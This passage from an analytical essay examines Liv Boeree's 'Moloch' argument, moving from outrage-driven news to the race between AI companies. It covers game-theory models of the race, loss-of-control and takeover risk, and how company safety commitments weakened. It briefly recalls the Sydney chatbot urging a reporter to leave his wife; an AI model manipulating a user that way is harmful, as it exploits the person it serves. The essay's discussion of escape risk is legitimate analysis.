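Fridman objected that subscriptions would only slow the spread of things online. Boeree replied that this was the point, because "virality is Moloch". Fridman disagreed. He believes most people would rather be good to one another than bad, and that engineers could build systems in which posts that challenge people and bring them together rise to the top.

Boeree conceded that positive stories sometimes go viral, but blamed the current structure for tilting virality towards Moloch. She proposed a field of research into posts that unite families who would normally argue at the dinner table. She called his idea of optimising virality for such topics a really good suggestion, but warned that there was no clean solution.

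The *Times* study gives Fridman more support than either of them mentioned. Awe and practical usefulness each raised an article's chance of making the most e-mailed list by 30%, almost as much as anger did. One article that scored highly for awe reported that a rare treatment had apparently cured an AIDS patient. Overall, positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones. Berger and Milkman suggest that people like to share things that reflect well on them.

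Upworthy's results are less encouraging, since joyful words reduced clicks. People may be more willing to share good news than to click on it. Still, Boeree's revised position is stronger than her original one, because she now blames a ranking system that someone could change.

### Do audiences simply want partisan news?

A rival explanation is that outlets are partisan because their audiences like it. American talk radio found a large audience for political anger in the 1980s, and cable news followed in the 1990s, long before social media feeds existed. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that US newspapers respond strongly to their readers' political preferences, while the owner's identity explains far less of their slant.

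If this is the main cause, many outlets are not in a trap. Like the factories upstream of the town, a channel with a loyal partisan audience makes money while the public suffers the harm, so it would resist a rule against partisan coverage.

But demand and competition can work together. When a few broadcasters shared a national audience, each had a reason not to offend half of it. With hundreds of channels, an outlet can do well by pleasing a small group, and rivals can lure that group away by pleasing it more. Demand can't explain why Twitter's algorithm selected political tweets that users did not prefer. Partisan taste probably explains much of what people choose to watch or subscribe to, and competition for engagement probably explains some of the extra anger in their feeds.

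Boeree's work also competes for attention. Her films have a demon as the villain and "Wars" in their titles, and YouTube lists the first with the words "Why Instagram Filters Are Destroying Us". Her 63-minute interview on the media for TRIGGERnometry was published as *How the Media Broke the World*, with a sponsor, a discount code and an offer of premium membership. She told Fridman that a social media expert had advised her to find one narrow theme and stick to it, advice she disliked because it oversimplifies.

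None of this makes her argument wrong, since anyone who criticises the contest for attention needs some attention to be heard. But critics could say that she adds to the alarm by alarming people about the media. Her experience also suggests that people who show restraint don't always lose. She told Clearer Thinking that she gained followers by taking a stand against beauty filters, and a news outlet that avoided outrage might attract readers who are tired of it.

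## From filters and headlines to the AI race

Boeree's main claim about AI is that the companies building it face the same kind of incentive as influencers and editors, and that they give up safety to stay competitive. She also claims that AI gives people in the older contests more powerful tools. She only hints at a third idea, that a damaged information system makes it harder to agree on what to do about AI.

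She argued for the first claim on Clearer Thinking, where she said that Google DeepMind was once alone in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined. In her view, each new entrant pushes the others to shift resources from safety to progress because the rewards are so large.

She defended the second claim on Hear This Idea, arguing that AI can help with almost any goal, so businesses will use it wherever it is profitable, including businesses that profit from harm. Her examples are alcohol companies with better marketing and, at the extreme, meth dealers with powerful AI. The same applies to news, where a language model can write hundreds of headlines for an editor to test. But these tools also help people with better aims, such as developing clean energy, and Boeree does not say which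 side will gain more.

She comes closest to the third claim in a remark about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. She expected the culture wars to split that debate "like everything else" and wanted a "culture war-proof" way to solve hard problems. Polling suggests that opinion on AI is less divided. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. People who think AI is advancing too quickly may still disagree about what to do.

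### The conversation with Schmachtenberger

The March 2023 conversation is mainly about the second claim. This outline is based on *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch* (2023), a set of timestamped notes on the conversation. The discussion starts with beauty filters, moves on to pollution and arms races, and arrives at what Schmachtenberger calls the meta-crisis, a period in which global catastrophic risks are becoming more numerous and more likely.

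His explanation is the "generator function" that Boeree borrowed, one of two he sets out in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*. The first is win-lose rivalry multiplied by exponential technology. People have always harmed one another to get ahead, but technology keeps increasing the damage they can do. The second is that the complicated systems people build, which cannot repair themselves, use up the complex natural systems they depend on. Moloch corresponds only to the first, because even a world government with no rivals could exhaust its soil.

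Schmachtenberger concludes that any civilisation that leaves these two processes in place will inevitably destroy itself. This is too strong, because it is true only if the yearly risk of such a catastrophe doesn't fall fast enough. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance over all future time is only about 18%. He can reply that new technology raises the risk, but he would need to show that safeguards can't keep pace.

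Schmachtenberger then compares capitalism to a misaligned superintelligence. In a well-known thought experiment, a very capable AI whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. He argues that the global economy already behaves like this, converting labour, ideas and natural resources into capital and using the intelligence of everyone who works in it. Nobody has to be in charge, because people decide what to do next based on prices and profits.

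Hear This Idea published a strong objection to this comparison from the writer Gwern, who argues that corporations are far stupider than the sum of their members and that selection acts on them only weakly, because they can't copy themselves reliably. The programme's notes also describe research by the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who found in data on more than 23,000 companies that profit per employee falls as a company grows. Boeree accepted much of this but replied that the inefficiency comes largely from human limits, such as slowness and concern for status, which groups of AI agents may not share. If she is right, the economy is a poor example of a superintelligence today, but AI could make it more like one.

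Schmachtenberger's case about AI is most persuasive on this point. AI can improve nearly every other technology, so it speeds up whatever people already have an incentive to do. A company that makes money by polluting can use AI to pollute more efficiently, even if no machine develops goals of its own, so the danger begins before AGI. Schmachtenberger sees the world heading towards either catastrophe or a surveillance state that prevents catastrophe by force, and wants a third future with checks on power. His more modest practical advice is that technologists should engage with arguments about risk, companies should widen the goals they pursue, and governments should cooperate. None of this explains how a company that widened its goals would survive competition from one that did not.

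### The TED talk

Boeree focused on the AI race in a talk at a TED meeting in October 2023. TED released it on YouTube on 9 November as *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. According to a summary of the talk, she started with beauty filters, moved on to clickbait, plastic waste and deforestation, then introduced Moloch as the mechanism behind them all and applied it to AI.

The order works well for an audience new to game theory. Boeree introduces the trap with beauty filters, which people know from their own phones, then uses news to extend it from private unhappiness to public harm. By the time she reaches AI, listeners have seen the same pattern several times, which makes the talk persuasive. But the earlier examples don't prove that the AI race has the same structure.

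She argued that AI companies compete for computing power, money and talented staff, and that the pressure to move quickly leaves too little time for safety testing. A chief executive who trusts their own team to build powerful AI safely has a further reason to hurry, because a less careful company may otherwise build it first. Most companies also have to satisfy investors.

Boeree criticised leaders' attitudes as well as their incentives. She quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance." Boeree told Eric Topol on his podcast Ground Truths that the remark reminded her of herself as a young poker player. She said a killer instinct suits a game that everyone has chosen to join, but not building a technology that affects people who never agreed to take part.

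Boeree thought smart regulation might help but that the people inside the race had the most influence. She asked leaders to admit the risks, put the common good ahead of their own success, and compete in a "race to the top" to have the best security standards and do the most alignment research. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### How close is the comparison?

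There are far fewer leading AI companies than influencers or news outlets, which by Boeree's reasoning should make agreement easier. Five companies form ten pairs of rivals that would need to reassure each other, while a thousand creators form 499,500. However, a pact among five companies also has to hold when a sixth arrives, and the governments behind the companies may be rivals too.

Cheating is harder to detect in the AI race than in news or beauty filters. Anyone can recognise a clickbait headline, and a good filter is harder to spot, but outsiders have almost no way of knowing that an AI company skipped a safety test or trained a dangerous model it never released. Detection isn't enough by itself, since recognising clickbait didn't stop the news from getting worse. Boeree has high hopes for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove a statement without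 revealing anything else. Greenberg told her of a proposal to use the idea in nuclear disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. AI companies would welcome something similar because they guard their methods, but a proof that a company ran a certain test doesn't show that the test was any good.

The contests also differ in how easily people can undo the damage. A creator can stop using filters tomorrow, though her opinion of her own face may take longer to recover. Readers who have lost trust in a newspaper may never return. The damage from AI varies much more in how reversible it is. Microsoft could restrict Sydney, the chatbot persona that urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife, but no company can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. Societies usually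 regulate an industry after it has done visible harm, and that approach fails if they cannot recover from the first serious accident.

Who suffers depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the user suffers most and the company, like the factories upstream of the town, may lose little. If an AI system escapes control, its builders suffer with everyone else, as on the polluted lake. Boeree worries most about this second case, which is also where her comparison with filters is weakest.

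### Would a company race towards its own ruin?

Filtering is a dominant strategy for a creator, meaning she does better by filtering, whatever her rivals do. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, doubts that the AI race works the same way. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compares the companies to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because they trust themselves to do it more carefully than a rival would.

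The fact that companies are racing does not prove that they are in a Moloch trap. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but they may be making a mistake. Boeree has come close to agreeing. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), she described the contest between the United States and China as a race to go off a cliff and said, "No one wins such a thing." If that were literally true and both sides knew it, neither would gain by racing, and the contest would not be a Moloch trap.

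*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* turns the objection into a model in which two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligent system. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If the first system works as intended, its builder wins and the other side loses; otherwise, it ruins both. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and ruin −90, with 0 if neither side builds.

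| Chance that the first system ruins both sides | Neither builds | One builds (builder's payoff first) | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 and 0 | 5 and −14 | −4.5 and −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 and 0 | −10 and −26 | −18 and −18 |

At 5%, a side does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had, which is Boeree's trap. At 20%, a side that builds alone gets −10 instead of the 0 it could have had by waiting. It should build only if it expects the other to build, since it would then get −18 by building and −26 by waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will stay. In this kind of coordination problem, both sides can keep a promise to wait out of self-interest, provided each believes the other will.

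If winning is worth *W* and ruin is a loss of *D*, the game changes when the chance of ruin passes *W* / (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With a chance of ruin *p*, waiting is the better choice if the other side will wait with a probability above (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*). If ruin is nine times as bad, that probability is 44% at a 20% risk and 81% at a 12% risk. Sides that think the risk is only just high enough to justify waiting therefore need to be almost sure that the other will wait.

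The best reply to Grace is that companies disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two leading AI researchers, expect people to stay in control, while Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, fears that they may not. Boeree told Topol that she hoped LeCun and Ng were right but had not heard a compelling argument from them. Suppose one side puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The optimist builds regardless, and the pessimist, expecting this, does better by building too. The problem grows with the number of companies. If each of ten independently has a 20% chance of settling on a low estimate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

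Private rewards make this worse. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a company's leader may believe fast progress will decide whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. Winning is worth far more than 10 to that person, so a gamble that is terrible for the public can look reasonable to them.

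Boeree's trap therefore describes product launches better than the race to superintelligence. She told The Last Invention that people she knows at the leading companies would like more time for testing but fear losing engineers who want to work on the newest products. A company can survive the embarrassment of a flawed chatbot, so it can gain from launching early. In the race to superintelligence, much depends on what the competitors believe. This strengthens one of her remedies, because convincing a company that its own system might destroy it could change what the company wants to do, whereas telling an influencer that filters hurt everyone does not remove her reason to use them.

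### Can leaders afford to slow down?

Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum as *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. A commenter who works on alignment, game theory and cooperative AI praised nearly all of it but doubted its advice to leaders. The commenter wrote that willingness to stop playing Moloch's game might not help at all, for example because leaders who tried "would just get fired". The commenter thought it matters more how free leaders are to hold back and how much they would lose by doing so, and would rather change conditions so that companies can compete on safety than tell them to.

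This is a sound correction. If a chief executive who slows down has an 80% chance of losing the job to someone who speeds up again, the sacrifice achieves almost nothing four times out of five. Liability rules or a binding limit on every company would make caution easier for leaders who already want it, and would also restrain those who don't.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, eight days after TED released the talk, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode shows that a board's formal power can count for little when employees and investors oppose its decision. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Boeree told Topol she had heard that the dispute was more about honesty.

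### The race to the top since 2023

In her talk, Boeree gave some credit to Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment, and DeepMind's scientific work, though Topol recalled her warning that these were still mostly words. OpenAI's promise was the first to fail, when the company disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

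Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, did better for a time. It committed the company not to train or release more dangerous models until it had matching safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months, as should happen in a race to the top. In May 2025, Anthropic followed the policy by applying stricter protections to a new model.

The pressure Boeree described then began to appear in AI companies' documents. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would not help while competitors pressed ahead. His reasoning closely resembles that of the fish farmer who switches off the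 filter, and it is the best evidence for Boeree's first claim.

If competitors are really trapped, they should also be willing to accept a rule that binds them all. There were signs of this by September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026) reported that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had backed a slowdown. It also reported that Murphy, a US senator, wanted binding rules because he did not trust the industry to police itself. President Trump favoured a voluntary accord, which the comedian Jon Stewart criticised in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

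Boeree's main concern in the November 2025 interview was the rivalry between the United States and China, which none of this settles. She said she would rather the United States won if there were no other option, because she prefers Western values of personal freedom, but she doubted that anyone could win under current conditions. She wanted both governments to exhaust diplomacy first and complained that nobody seemed to be trying it in public. Her model is nuclear disarmament, in which the superpowers reduced their arsenals step by step while checking each other's progress. Inspectors could check those reductions by counting missiles, but governments have not yet agreed on what to count under an AI treaty.
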